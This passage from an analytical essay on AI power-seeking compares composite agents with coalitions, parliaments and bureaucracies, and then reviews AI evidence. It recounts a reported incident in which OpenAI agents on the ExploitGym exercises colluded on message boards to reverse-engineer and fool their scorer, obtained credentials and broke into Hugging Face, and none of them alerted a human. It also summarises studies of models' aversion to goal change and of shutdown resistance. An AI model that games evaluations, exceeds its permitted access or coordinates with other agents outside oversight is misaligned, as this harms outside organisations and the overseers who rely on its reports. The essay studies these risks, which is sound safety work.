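If every member expects to gain from a longer run, the members will resist shutdown under any of these rules, as a single-minded agent would. The default determines the outcome only when the members disagree and have vetoes. In the table, only members with separate shutdown times refuse the script under every rule and default, because the script makes each of them worse off.

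These agents are neutral only about their own shutdown. A neutral agent might still create other agents that resist shutdown on its behalf, if that served its goals no matter when it was shut down itself. One of the researchers acknowledged in the discussion of the training results that POST alone doesn't rule this out. But exact copies of the agent would also be neutral, and a neutral agent wouldn't give anything up to delay its own shutdown by hiding what it was doing, so people would probably notice.

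Neutrality also does not make an agent accept changes to its goals while it is running. Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so being hit by a car does not count as shutdown, and a neutral robot will still try to avoid it. Changing an agent's goals mid-run could have the same effect as a collision, because the agent would then achieve less, by its current goals, in a run of the same length. Operators who want to change such an agent's goals would therefore do better to shut it down first.

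## What coalitions, bureaucracies and veto systems have done

Coalition governments, parliaments and states with competing ministries are composite agents whose members are real people and groups rather than a way to describe the agent's choices. Historians and political scientists have studied how such bodies gained and used power. Their findings can help test the theory, though human institutions differ from artificial agents in important ways.

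### Coalitions that expanded further than their members wanted

Before the First World War, Germany antagonized Britain, France and Russia at the same time, although no major group in the country had set out to do so. Heavy industry and the navy wanted a battle fleet, which alarmed Britain. Landowners wanted tariffs on grain, which hurt Russian exporters. The army wanted plans for a quick offensive war, which threatened France and Russia. Each group supported the others' projects to win support for its own, a trade that political scientists call logrolling.

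In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder uses logrolling to explain why great powers so often expand until they damage themselves. His five cases are Germany in the early twentieth century, Japan between the world wars, Victorian Britain, the Soviet Union after 1945 and the United States during the Cold War. He argues that in each case, groups with narrow interests in colonies, military spending or economic self-sufficiency formed a coalition, and the state took on all their projects together.

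Groups can together take on more ventures than any of them wants. Suppose three groups each have a venture abroad that is worth 4 to its sponsor and makes the country one new enemy. Because enemies may join forces, one enemy does 1 unit of harm to every group, two do 3 and three do 6. Each group gains by adding its own venture whatever the others do, since it gets 4 and suffers at most 3 more in harm. But with all three ventures under way, every group is worse off by 2 than with none, so any of them would veto the whole package if it could. This outcome depends on each group being able to go ahead with its own venture, or on the groups making their deals one at a time.

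The groups also need the public to accept the burdens of expansion. According to Snyder, they argue that the country can be safe only if it expands, and the leaders who hold the coalition together repeat this argument, which he calls the central myth of empire. In one version, a single loss leads to others, like falling dominoes. In 1898, British leaders feared that a handful of French explorers at Fashoda, on the upper Nile, could set off a chain of events ending in the loss of India and the collapse of the British economy. In another version, conquest makes a country self-sufficient. Japanese expansionists used this argument, but no conquest made Japan self-sufficient.

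Kelly (2012), in *China & Snyder's "Myths of Empire" (1)*, thinks "oligarchy" describes the system in Snyder's theory better than "pluralism", because power lies with a few concentrated interests, mostly in heavy industry and the military. None of these groups really wants a war, but their combined demands produce a more belligerent ideology than any of them would alone.

Snyder's account is the best historical support for the view that rivalry among an agent's members drives the agent to expand, but it faces several objections. One is that, as Snyder acknowledges, the people who spread the myths often came to believe them. If they did, they eventually wanted the expansion they got, and the claim that nobody wanted so much is true only of their original aims.

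Realists, who explain what states do mainly by international competition, can object that a state with one purpose might have expanded too, since Japan depended on imported raw materials and Germany had powerful neighbours on both sides. Snyder answers that Germany and Japan persisted even when their policies were plainly making them less safe, whereas most other great powers learned from the resistance they met. Theories that blame divided control also have trouble explaining Germany under Hitler, because a dictator expanded far more recklessly than the coalition before 1914 had.

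Another problem is that all five countries were great powers that expanded, so comparing them can show which went to extremes but not how often logrolling leads to expansion. Switzerland has had broad coalition governments for decades without seeking an empire, although a small country has fewer opportunities.

### Vetoes and the pace of change

The United States was slow to expand overseas. *Strong State, Weaker Theory*, a review in The National Interest of Fareed Zakaria's book on the subject, notes that the country had the size, population and wealth of a major power well before 1898. Zakaria attributes the delay to the weak central government presidents had to work with and to Congress's power to refuse them. In 1870, for example, the Senate rejected a treaty to annex the Dominican Republic, which needed a two-thirds majority but got only half the votes.

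But the delay ended when supporters of expansion found a procedure with a lower threshold. A treaty to annex Hawaii also lacked the votes it needed in the Senate, so in 1898 Congress annexed the islands by joint resolution, which required only a simple majority in each house.

The political scientist George Tsebelis developed a general theory of such obstacles. A veto player is a person or body that must agree before policy can change, such as a president, a legislative chamber or a party in a coalition. Tsebelis predicts that policy will change less when there are more veto players and when their ideologies are further apart. The reasoning is the same as in Wentworth's committee model.

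He tested this prediction in *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (1999), using 75 significant laws on working time and conditions that 15 Western European countries passed between 1981 and 1991. Governments whose parties were further apart passed fewer such laws. When he analyzed each type of government separately, however, the result was statistically significant only for minimal winning cabinets, which are coalitions that would lose their majority if any party left.

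*Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* (Angelova, Bäck and colleagues, 2017) used more than 1,000 country reports to count about 5,600 reforms of social, labour, economic and tax policy in 13 countries over 20 years. Across all governments, the ideological distance between the coalition parties made no detectable difference to the number of reforms. In minimal winning cabinets, however, the predicted number fell from about 21 a year for the most united governments to about 14 for the most divided.

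Angelova and colleagues explain the difference by which parties actually hold a veto. A coalition with more parties than it needs can pass a law over one party's objection. That party can threaten to resign, but the threat is weak if the others would keep their majority. A minority government needs votes from the opposition, so counting only the governing parties misses some of the vetoes. The theory therefore works best where the governing parties are the same as the parties that hold vetoes.

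Other tests have had mixed results. A study of labour reforms in 20 democracies found that veto players limit what ministers can do. *No Irish Need Apply?* (Conley and Bekafigo, 2010) examined Irish legislation from 1949 to 2000 and found that ideological distance had only a marginal effect. A study of whether 17 democracies ratified international labour conventions found no support for the theory. An extra body may also do more than block laws. Law & Liberty's *Testing the Logic of Veto Points* notes that the second chamber of the US Congress can propose its own laws as well as reject the first chamber's.

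External pressure can matter as much as internal disagreement. Angelova and colleagues found that governments introduced about a quarter more reforms in years when the economy shrank, and also more when their views differed sharply from their predecessors'.

This evidence supports the view that vetoes hold a composite agent at its default, at least when every member's consent is really necessary, but it doesn't show that vetoes keep the agent small. Angelova and colleagues cite work showing that countries with many veto players tend to keep their existing budget deficits and inflation rates, whether high or low.

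Vetoes can also give individual members more freedom. Tsebelis argues in *Veto Players* that judges and officials are more independent when policy is hard to change. If an agency expands its powers and politicians can't agree on a law to limit it, the agency keeps those powers. A system of vetoes may therefore restrain the state as a whole while allowing parts of it to gain power.

### Two bodies that required unanimity

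Unlike most parliaments and governments, the Sejm, the parliament of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, could not act without everyone's consent. Under a rule called the liberum veto, any deputy could end a session by objecting, which also cancelled everything the session had passed. A deputy first used the rule this way in 1652. During the reign of Augustus III, from the 1730s to 1763, only one session passed any laws.

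The veto prevented the state from gathering power even when most of its members wanted more. The Sejm couldn't agree on the taxes for a large army while Russia, Prussia and Austria were building theirs. Foreign governments also learned that they could stop a reform by bribing a single deputy. The constitution of 1791 abolished the veto, but the neighbours had already taken part of the country, and by 1795 they had divided the rest.

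Poland is strong evidence that vetoes can restrain a composite agent. The restraint also left the Commonwealth exposed to rivals without such a restraint, which shows why members might want to abolish vetoes. The nobles could avoid the veto by forming a confederation, a temporary league whose assembly decided by majority vote.

The European Union has gained a great deal of power under a unanimity rule. All its members must ratify any change to its founding treaties and approve any new member. It nevertheless grew from six countries in the 1950s to 27 today. Its responsibilities, which began with coal, steel and a common market, now include a currency that most members share.

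The European Community's members agreed to waive some of their vetoes, as John and David did with their pizza contract. In the Single European Act of 1986, they unanimously agreed to let a weighted majority decide most measures for completing the single market. They kept the veto in areas where they expected to lose more from being outvoted, including taxation and most foreign policy.

They also compensated members that might have refused. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992, which set up the common currency, provided for a fund to help the poorer countries. Danish voters rejected the treaty, then accepted it a year later after Denmark secured exemptions from the currency and from defence cooperation. Bargaining didn't always succeed. French and Dutch voters rejected a proposed European constitution in 2005, though the governments put much of its content into a later treaty.

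The Union's history fits the view that members with different goals will agree to gain power if they first settle how to share the benefits. It also gives some support to the more hopeful view of bargaining, since the members' compromises protected small countries as well as large ones. But much of the Union's new power came from its members, who gave up some control over their own affairs to gain influence over one another's. Later members applied to join, so the way the Union gained power was very different from seizing a neighbour's resources.

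Some of the members' agreements harmed outsiders. For decades, the European Union protected its farmers with tariffs and sold surplus food abroad at subsidized prices. This hurt farmers outside the Union, who had no veto over these policies.

### Spending from a shared budget

There is more data on public spending than on treaties or wars. Weingast, Shepsle and Johnsen argued in 1981 that a legislature with more districts will spend more wastefully, a prediction known as the law of 1/n. If a country has n equal districts, each pays only 1/n of the cost of a project that benefits it alone, so its representative has a reason to ask for projects that cost more than they are worth to the country. Groups that draw on a common stock face the same temptation in Lane and Tornell's model.

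Bawn and Rosenbluth (2006), in *Short versus Long Coalitions*, apply the idea to parties in government. In their example, society has five equal groups, and each wants a project that benefits only itself. A project of size x gives its group a benefit of x and costs x², which all five groups share equally. The group therefore gains

x − x²/5,

which is largest when x = 2.5.

Three of the groups control the government. If one party represents all three, it counts the costs that each project imposes on the other two groups, so it chooses x to maximize x − 3x²/5. This gives projects of size 5/6, or about 0.83. If each group has its own party and each party controls its own project, all three projects have size 2.5. The table also shows what each arrangement is worth to the groups after subtracting their share of the costs.

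| Parties in government | Size of the three projects | Total cost | Net gain of the governing groups | Net gain of the other two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, for all three groups | 0.83 each | 2.1 | 0.42 each | −0.42 each |
| Two, one of which represents two groups | 1.25, 1.25 and 2.5 | 9.4 | −0.63, −0.63 and 0.63 | −1.9 each |
| Three | 2.5 each | 18.8 | −1.25 each | −3.75 each |

With three parties, the government spends three times as much as any one group would choose if it set the whole budget. Even the groups in power would be better off with no projects. As in Snyder's theory, the members together go further than any one of them wanted. A single party avoids this because it answers to its supporters for total spending, but it still makes the two excluded groups pay for things they don't use.

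Bawn and Rosenbluth tested the prediction on 17 European countries from 1970 to 1998. They controlled for economic conditions, the previous year's spending, the number of parties in parliament and lasting differences between countries. Each additional party in government raised public spending by nearly half a percentage point of national income. That is a substantial amount, but far smaller than the ninefold increase in the example. Parties in a real coalition can limit one another's spending, for instance through a written agreement before they take office.

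Blais, Kim and Foucault (2010), in *Public Spending, Public Deficits, and Government Coalitions*, contrasted this argument with Tsebelis's. If each party controls its own ministries, coalitions should spend more. If each party can veto changes to the budget, coalitions should find it harder both to raise and to cut spending. They compared how governments in more than 30 parliamentary democracies responded to deficits and surpluses between 1972 and 2000.

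Blais and colleagues found that single-party governments adjusted their spending more readily than coalitions, which had trouble cutting it when money was short and increasing it when money was plentiful. This may explain some of Bawn and Rosenbluth's earlier result. Blais and colleagues point out that about 70 per cent of the cases in that sample had deficits, so the coalitions may have spent more because they failed to cut spending rather than because they were eager to expand it.

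On this evidence, the same coalition can look greedy in a bad year and restrained in a good one. Its behavior depends on whether its members control separate budgets or hold vetoes over a shared one. Blais and colleagues also left military spending out of their measure, so their results provide little evidence about whether coalitions build up power to use against other countries.

### The size of legislatures

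The law of 1/n is about the number of legislators, which has been easier to study. Early work generally supported it. *Legislative organization and government spending* (Bradbury and Crain, 2001) compared democratic countries and found that the size of the legislature affected spending whether it had one chamber or two.

Such comparisons have a serious weakness, because governments that spend a lot may need more legislators to oversee the spending. Pettersson-Lidbom (2011), in *Does the Size of the Legislature Affect the Size of Government?*, avoided this problem with a regression-discontinuity design, using a Finnish law that ties the size of local councils to population. A municipality with 2,000 inhabitants must have 17 councillors, and one with 2,001 must have 21. Municipalities just above and just below a threshold should otherwise be much alike, so a jump in spending at the threshold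 would probably be due to the larger council.

His data covered 391 municipalities from 1977 to 2002, during which the law forced 123 changes in council size. When he compared each municipality before and after a change, and allowed for the gradual effect of population, he found that a council with 10 per cent more members spent 0.8 to 0.9 per cent less. An ordinary comparison had suggested that it spent about 2 per cent more. Spending changed in the first year of the new council and not before, so it is less likely that something else caused the change.

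Estimates from Swedish municipalities were similar but very imprecise, because there were so few forced changes in council size. The original theory, by Weingast, Shepsle and Johnsen, is about legislators who each represent one district and want projects for it. Finnish and Swedish councillors represent the whole municipality, so neither country is an ideal test of the theory.

Freire, Mignozzetti and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Legislature Size on Public Spending*, combined 30 studies, 14 from the United States, to test the "law of 1/n", which predicts that larger legislatures spend more. They found no reliable effect of size on spending in either direction for any of seven combinations of measures. The studies disagreed widely, partly because of their methods. All four that used regression discontinuities found that larger legislatures spent less. The law had more support in single-chamber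 legislatures, where no second chamber can block spending.

Adding members to a legislature might not increase spending. Crowley, in *The Law of 1/n Revisited*, argues that a larger legislature also has more difficulty putting together a deal that can pass, so spending need not keep rising with the number of members. Other theorists have shown that when a project's benefits spill over into neighbouring districts, having more districts can reduce spending. Members may have as strong a motive to draw on a common budget as the law assumes, but total spending depends on what they have to do to act on that motive.

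### Officials who want larger budgets

Pettersson-Lidbom's own explanation for the Finnish result involves another kind of member, the officials who run public services. The economist William Niskanen argued in 1971 that heads of government bureaus try to maximize their budgets. They can succeed because they know what their services cost and the politicians who fund those services do not.

Suppose a council values q clinics at 12q − q², and each clinic costs 8. The council would do best with two clinics, which it values at 20 and which cost 16, for a gain of 4. But only the health bureau knows the cost, and it can present its budget as all or nothing. It proposes four clinics at a total cost of 32. The council values four clinics at 32, so it has no reason to refuse. The bureau gets twice the budget that would be best for the council, and the council gains nothing.

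In Finland and Sweden, local government employs roughly a fifth of all workers, and most councillors do the job in their spare time. Larger councils had fewer municipal employees and lower running costs. Pettersson-Lidbom suggests this is because a larger council has more hours to supervise its officials. Spending on buildings and other capital projects hardly varied with council size, although legislators would be expected to trade such projects with one another.

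This supports Niskanen only indirectly, because the study measured staff and spending, not what officials wanted. A referee suggested a milder interpretation, in which officials find it easier to persuade a small council that a task needs more people and money. On either reading, a member of a composite agent gains resources when the other members can't check its claims.

The political scientist Patrick Dunleavy disputed the assumption that officials want large budgets. Ministries pass much of their money straight on to others. If pension payments rise by a billion, the head of the pensions ministry gets more administrative work but no more freedom to decide. Dunleavy argued that senior officials would rather do interesting policy work in a small office close to the centre of power, and will reshape their bureaus to get it, which he called bureau-shaping. Such officials may be glad to hand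 off large staffs and routine services.

British government after 1988 fits his account in one respect. Within about a decade, most civil servants had moved into separate executive agencies, which left smaller departments to advise ministers. Bureau heads who cared only about size would have had strong reason to resist. But ministers ordered the change, so it doesn't show what officials preferred.

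Both theories predict rivalry between the parts of a government, but they differ on whether this rivalry makes the government larger. Niskanen's officials compete for money, while Dunleavy's compete for influence over decisions, which one official can gain from another without the government taking more from outside. The Finnish study gives Niskanen's theory some support where supervision is weak, but it doesn't show that bureaus typically seek larger budgets. A municipality's budget is also a poor measure of its power over people outside its borders.

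### How far the comparison with institutions goes

The institutions people study are a selected sample. Poland's neighbours absorbed it after it failed to build its power, and many lesser states disappeared in the same way. If states that cannot expand are more likely to vanish, the survivors will seem more inclined to expand than composite agents are in general. Institutions whose members couldn't cooperate may also have broken up early and left few records.

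A state surrounded by armed rivals has reason to arm whether one ruler or ten ministries control it. To show that internal rivalry caused the expansion, a historian would need a similar state, in a similar position, with one consistent purpose. No such state exists, because even a dictator has generals and officials with aims of their own. Bawn and Rosenbluth treat even a single governing party as a coalition of groups. Studies of coalitions therefore compare different ways of combining many members, rather than comparing a group with a single agent.

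The Finnish data come closest to a controlled comparison, since they compare the same municipalities before and after their councils changed size. But going from 17 councillors to 21 is too different from going from one member to two for the data to tell us much about the latter. The municipalities also couldn't go to war, print money or take land from their neighbours, so the data don't show how council size affects those ways of seeking power.

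Human members can usually leave. Britain left the European Union in 2020, and a party can bring down a coalition by resigning from it. Being able to leave protects members that the others might exploit, and gives them a reason to build up resources they could take with them. The parts of a single artificial agent may have no way to leave. They would then be like the surplus party in an oversized coalition, which has little leverage unless the rules give it a formal veto.

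Finally, the members of institutions are people, who want many things besides what their office represents. A defence minister may want a larger army, but he may also want to win the next election, see friends and avoid a war in which his children might fight. These other wants limit how hard he pushes for the army and give him something in common with the finance minister. A member that cared about only one thing would have neither of these reasons to hold back.

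## What AI groups and inconsistent models have done

A group of AI agents can consist almost entirely of copies of one model, so its members may have much less to disagree about than the members of a parliament. A single model can also look divided, for example if it answers the same question differently each time. But that inconsistency may be just noise, so it is a separate kind of evidence from the behavior of groups.

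### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could attack software by launching tens of thousands of agents on a set of exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but many found they could leave one another messages on an internal server that supplied software. Some of them then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

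*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the attackers ran on one internal research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

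ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets can't be broken into in the specified way, and agents given such targets began looking for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scoring system would check how they had obtained the flags, so they set out to learn how it worked and how to fool it. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the flags they already had.

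Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models had been looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues later concluded that the agents were mainly seeking information about the scorer. The investigators used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, and 66 in gaining credentials or shared infrastructure more generally. The scorer was the main motive for about 60, and solutions or records for about 30. These two motives were often hard to separate, and the investigators had no time to check the classifications closely.

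The 66 are the most relevant to instrumental convergence. Many agents had no clear idea how access to Hugging Face would help them, but expected to find something useful there. That is close to seeking power before knowing what to use it for. However, they wanted the access for a test that would last a few days, so the incident is weaker evidence about agents with long-term plans.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI called the agents' actions a byproduct of trying to solve the evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described them as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. Both can be true, because the agents pursued a passing score by means their instructions ruled out.

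### Agreement among near-copies

Each agent had its own exercise, but a general way to fool the scorer would have helped them all, and one agent's success did not hurt the others. These conditions make it about as easy as possible for members to agree on gaining power. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in.

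Bostrom's suggestion of counting agents by their final values gives no clear answer for this group. It had about 1,200 goals if each agent wanted only to pass its own exercise, but just one if they all wanted the group to succeed. Their behaviour suggests some of both motives. Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding, and agents shared discoveries that didn't improve their own scores. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own exercises, because the results would be useful to the others.

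Many of these volunteers had little to lose, because they had already seen their flag by a route they expected the scorer to punish and thought they had probably failed. Another agent, which still hoped to pass, planned an experiment on the scorer but cancelled it because the risk to its own result outweighed the likely benefit. The agents therefore seem to have given some weight to the group without ignoring their own tasks.

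The lack of free-riding is also weaker evidence of cooperation than it may seem, because the agents mostly shared information, which they could give away and still have. In Lane and Tornell's model of groups that raid a common stock, by contrast, whatever one group takes is gone for the others. An experiment in which the agents had to divide a limited supply of computing power would be a much harder test.

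One handover between agents fits Bostrom's point that an agent has less reason to survive if a copy can carry on its work. The agent that started the main message board later gave its notes to a newer agent that had the same exercise and a much larger budget. The newer agent then coordinated hundreds of others. Switching off the first agent after the handover would have done little to stop the project.

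The incident doesn't show whether the group would have resisted shutdown. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended those agents' runs, but don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

### Vetoes that nobody had to respect

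The agents had no fixed rule for making decisions together, so they were at most a loose composite agent. But they did invent some conventions that let an agent own a piece of shared work, ask others to hold off on changing it, or veto a proposal.

One veto clearly worked. An agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and first asked the other agents for consent. One of them objected that this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to get into a system, and the first agent dropped the idea. The agent that objected had earlier found the first working Hugging Face credentials, so it did not have the same scruples about breaking into a company's computers.

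Other vetoes offered less protection. One agent announced a risky step and said it would go ahead unless someone objected, but waited only about 40 seconds. Silence counted as consent, so an agent that was busy or hadn't read the message lost its veto. Under a unanimity rule, silence would have left the default in place.

Agents could also ignore one another's requests. One asked everybody to hold off, then found that someone had overwritten its work. After another agent accidentally impersonated a colleague, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. But in at least one case, an agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Members face these difficulties when nothing outside the group enforces their agreements.

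At least one agent recognized the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. That changed nothing for the others, whereas an enforced unanimity rule would have let it stop the attack. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a 1-in-200 chance of objecting, the chance of at least one objection would be

1 − 0.995^1,200 ≈ 99.8 per cent.

Without vetoes, the same arithmetic makes an attack more likely. If each agent had a 1-in-200 chance of finding a way in and telling the others, at least one would almost certainly do so. In July, a single agent found the credentials and then a first way of extracting data. Hundreds of others switched to the attack after a second agent confirmed that the method worked. Copies of one model are unlikely to be independent, though, so they would tend to object together or not at all.

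Objections also seem to weaken when others are already taking part. Many agents acknowledged that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks, but few limited their actions as a result. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found that only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none alerted one.

### What else could explain the cooperation

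Training may explain much of the cooperation. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. The agents may also have treated requests on the message board as instructions. The coordinator with the large budget sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it.

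According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had been using improvised message boards since May, and the internal research model was in training while one was available. Training may therefore have rewarded the model for getting help this way. If so, the incident shows what agents do once they have learned to cooperate, and agents trained differently might have ignored one another.

The incident also doesn't show that being in a group made the agents seek more power, because a single agent working on a single task had already tried to gain access that OpenAI had denied it. On 8 May, before any message board existed, an agent in training had a spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't reach, though OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. The agent tried to break through the same kind of internal server to get internet access, and failed.

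Working as a group seems to have made the agents more capable. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone, though they say confirming this would take more experiments. For instance, an agent could rig its own run to send the others information about the scorer after it had finished, which would not help an agent working alone. But the group never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period the researchers studied.

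The investigation was also limited to dates that OpenAI chose and seven questions that OpenAI and the investigators agreed on. The records were so long that AI agents did most of the reading, and they sometimes made errors. The investigators couldn't ask the research model new questions because OpenAI had deactivated it. Nobody outside the company can easily find out what the same model would have done alone, or with other agents whose goals conflicted with its own.

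### How consistent models' preferences are

Studies of single models test whether a model's choices fit together as those of an agent with one goal would. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 language models on 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models chose between two outcomes at a time. The researchers repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options, and looked for a utility function that could account for the answers.

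The larger models were more consistent. They gave more decisive answers, and a utility function predicted their choices better. They also had fewer circular preferences (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A). In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled sets of three outcomes had this pattern.

The largest models' low rate of circular preferences is some evidence against one kind of composite agent, in which members decide between each pair of outcomes by majority vote. If three members rank three outcomes at random, the result is circular in one case out of 18, or about 5.6 per cent. The largest models' preferences were circular much less often than this. But majority voting rarely produces cycles when members have similar rankings, a committee with vetoes needn't produce any, and a weighted sum of the members' utilities never does. Low circularity therefore can't show that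 a model has only one member.

The tests also couldn't distinguish a preferential gap from indifference. Models had to pick one of two outcomes, and a model with either a gap or indifference might pick each about half the time. To tell the two apart, the researchers would have had to repeat the question with one outcome slightly improved.

Mazeika and colleagues also compared the value that models placed on a lottery with the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The two were closer in larger models, and they would be equal for an expected utility maximizer. An agent that took the geometric average of its members' utilities would often value a lottery differently from the average of its outcomes.

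Models with more consistent preferences did not favour every kind of power more strongly. Mazeika and colleagues rated each outcome by how much power it would give an AI, and compared these ratings with the models' preferences. Models of all sizes moderately favoured non-coercive power. Larger models tended to be strongly averse to power that depended on physical force, though there were exceptions.

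The results on goal change were more worrying. Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and asked how much the model liked those futures. Larger models were more averse to reversals of their stronger preferences. The researchers point out that this doesn't show that models actively resist changes to their values.

These are all answers to questions about hypothetical worlds, and models may act differently when they have a task to complete. The agents that attacked Hugging Face often described what they were doing as out of bounds and did it anyway. That is a reason not to rely on stated preferences alone, though it doesn't directly contradict the study, because those agents ran on much newer models.

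### How consistent models' mistakes are

A second way to measure consistency is to give a model the same task many times and see whether it goes wrong in the same way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. The measure of incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

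Suppose an agent should leave a neighbour's units alone but always takes 4. Its squared error is 16, all from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A second agent takes 8 units half the time and nothing the rest of the time. It also takes 4 on average, so its squared bias is 16, but its variance is 16 too. Half its error therefore comes from variance, and its incoherence is 50 per cent. In the long run, the neighbour loses as much to this less consistent agent as to the first.

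Hägele and colleagues tested several models released in 2025 on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This was partly because hard questions take longer. But when the researchers compared attempts at the same question, variance again made up a larger share of the error in the longer ones, although they were about as accurate.

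In one family of models, the larger ones were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, they were as incoherent as the smaller ones or more so, though Hägele and colleagues describe this trend as noisy. They also trained small models to imitate a program that steadily minimizes a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the models learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

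In one test, the researchers repeatedly asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 the same question about being disconnected, and it gave a different response nearly every time. A single answer to such a question, whether reassuring or alarming, is therefore poor evidence of what the model would do on another occasion.

The two studies can both be right. Mazeika and colleagues combined many answers to short questions, which averages out most of the variation that Hägele and colleagues set out to measure. A model can have stable preferences on average and still act erratically in any one attempt at a long task.

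Neither study shows that inconsistent models have competing members. If a model had two, its answers might cluster around two options, and a change in the wording might reliably favour one of them. Random errors would be more scattered. Even if a model's answers fit the first pattern well, that would be weak evidence that the members are real, as Lee, Kondor and Ngo warn about their own theory of members inside neural networks. Variation can also be deliberate, as in agents trained to choose at random how long they run.

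### Whether inconsistency makes power-seeking less likely

Gaining lasting power usually takes many steps that build on one another. Suppose a plan has 20 steps and an agent has a 90 per cent chance of carrying out each one correctly. Its chance of completing the plan is

0.9^20 ≈ 12 per cent.

When mistakes are hard to undo, an erratic agent is less likely than a consistent one to succeed at a long plan. Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced systems to resemble industrial accidents more often than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

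They give an important exception. If developers train a model towards a badly chosen objective, making the model more capable will reduce its other errors but not the error that comes from the objective, so bias would make up most of the remaining error. The agents in July had an objective like this, because they were trying to get a passing score on exercises that they couldn't honestly pass.

Groups can also correct their members' mistakes. If a second agent independently retries each step the first one fails, the chance of success at each step rises from 90 to 99 per cent, and the chance of completing the plan rises to about 82 per cent. In July, agents reproduced one another's discoveries before building on them and quickly abandoned some wrong theories.

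Hägele and colleagues found a similar effect when they averaged a model's answers. The variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, and the bias stayed the same. If 16 copies of the agent that takes either 8 units or nothing acted on the average of their choices, the variance would fall from 16 to 1 and incoherence from 50 to about 6 per cent. The copies would usually take close to 4 units. Hägele and colleagues note that many real actions can't be repeated and averaged like this. Agents can still compare their plans before they act, though.

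A group of near-copies can be more consistent than any one of them and still keep any faults they share. The inconsistency of single models is therefore a poor safeguard if the models can talk to one another. Members with different goals might correct each other less readily, because one member could gain from another's mistake.

### An experiment to separate the views

None of this evidence compares a single agent with a composite agent on the same task. An experiment could make this comparison using the gardens and libraries. Every agent would run on the same model with the same total computing budget and start with 10 units. It would be able to take more from a neighbour, but its instructions would forbid this. Researchers would record how much it took, whether it interfered with an off switch, and whether it accepted a change of goal.

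| Agent | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| One member that wants gardens | the baseline |
| Two members that both want gardens | the effect of adding a member |
| One wants gardens and one libraries, with a weighted sum | the effect of different goals without vetoes |
| The same two members, with a veto on leaving the default | whether vetoes restrain the agent |
| The same two members, bargaining over a common stock | whether bargaining makes them more cooperative |
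| The same two members, bargaining with private stores | whether rivalry drives expansion |

The researchers would need to run the veto condition again, once with continued running as the default and once with shutdown as the default. They should also include members with exactly opposite goals, because members who want gardens and members who want libraries can still make deals at the neighbour's expense. A separate program would have to enforce the decision rule, or vetoes might have as little effect as they did on the message board.

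The hardest part would be giving the members real goals. A model told to promote libraries may only be role-playing, and may abandon the goal when another member argues well for gardens. The researchers could first test each member alone and use only those that kept pursuing their goal under pressure.

Comparing single agents with agents that have vetoes would also take many runs, because models are so inconsistent. If single agents took the neighbour's units 30 per cent of the time and agents with vetoes did so 15 per cent of the time, about 120 runs of each would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 2 and 1 per cent, it would take about 2,300 runs of each.

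## Whether the case for AI risk needs coherence theorems

Language models often contradict themselves, yet agents running on them broke into Hugging Face. One prominent argument for AI risk nevertheless starts from the claim that advanced agents will be consistent. This is the coherence argument:

1. Unless an agent can be represented as an expected utility maximizer, it is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
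2. Sufficiently advanced AI agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. Such agents will therefore be representable as expected utility maximizers.
4. Expected utility maximizers tend to gather resources, resist shutdown and protect their goals.
5. Advanced AI agents will therefore tend to do these things.

If the argument works, an agent whose members have vetoes would either keep losing things it wants or become an agent with one utility function.

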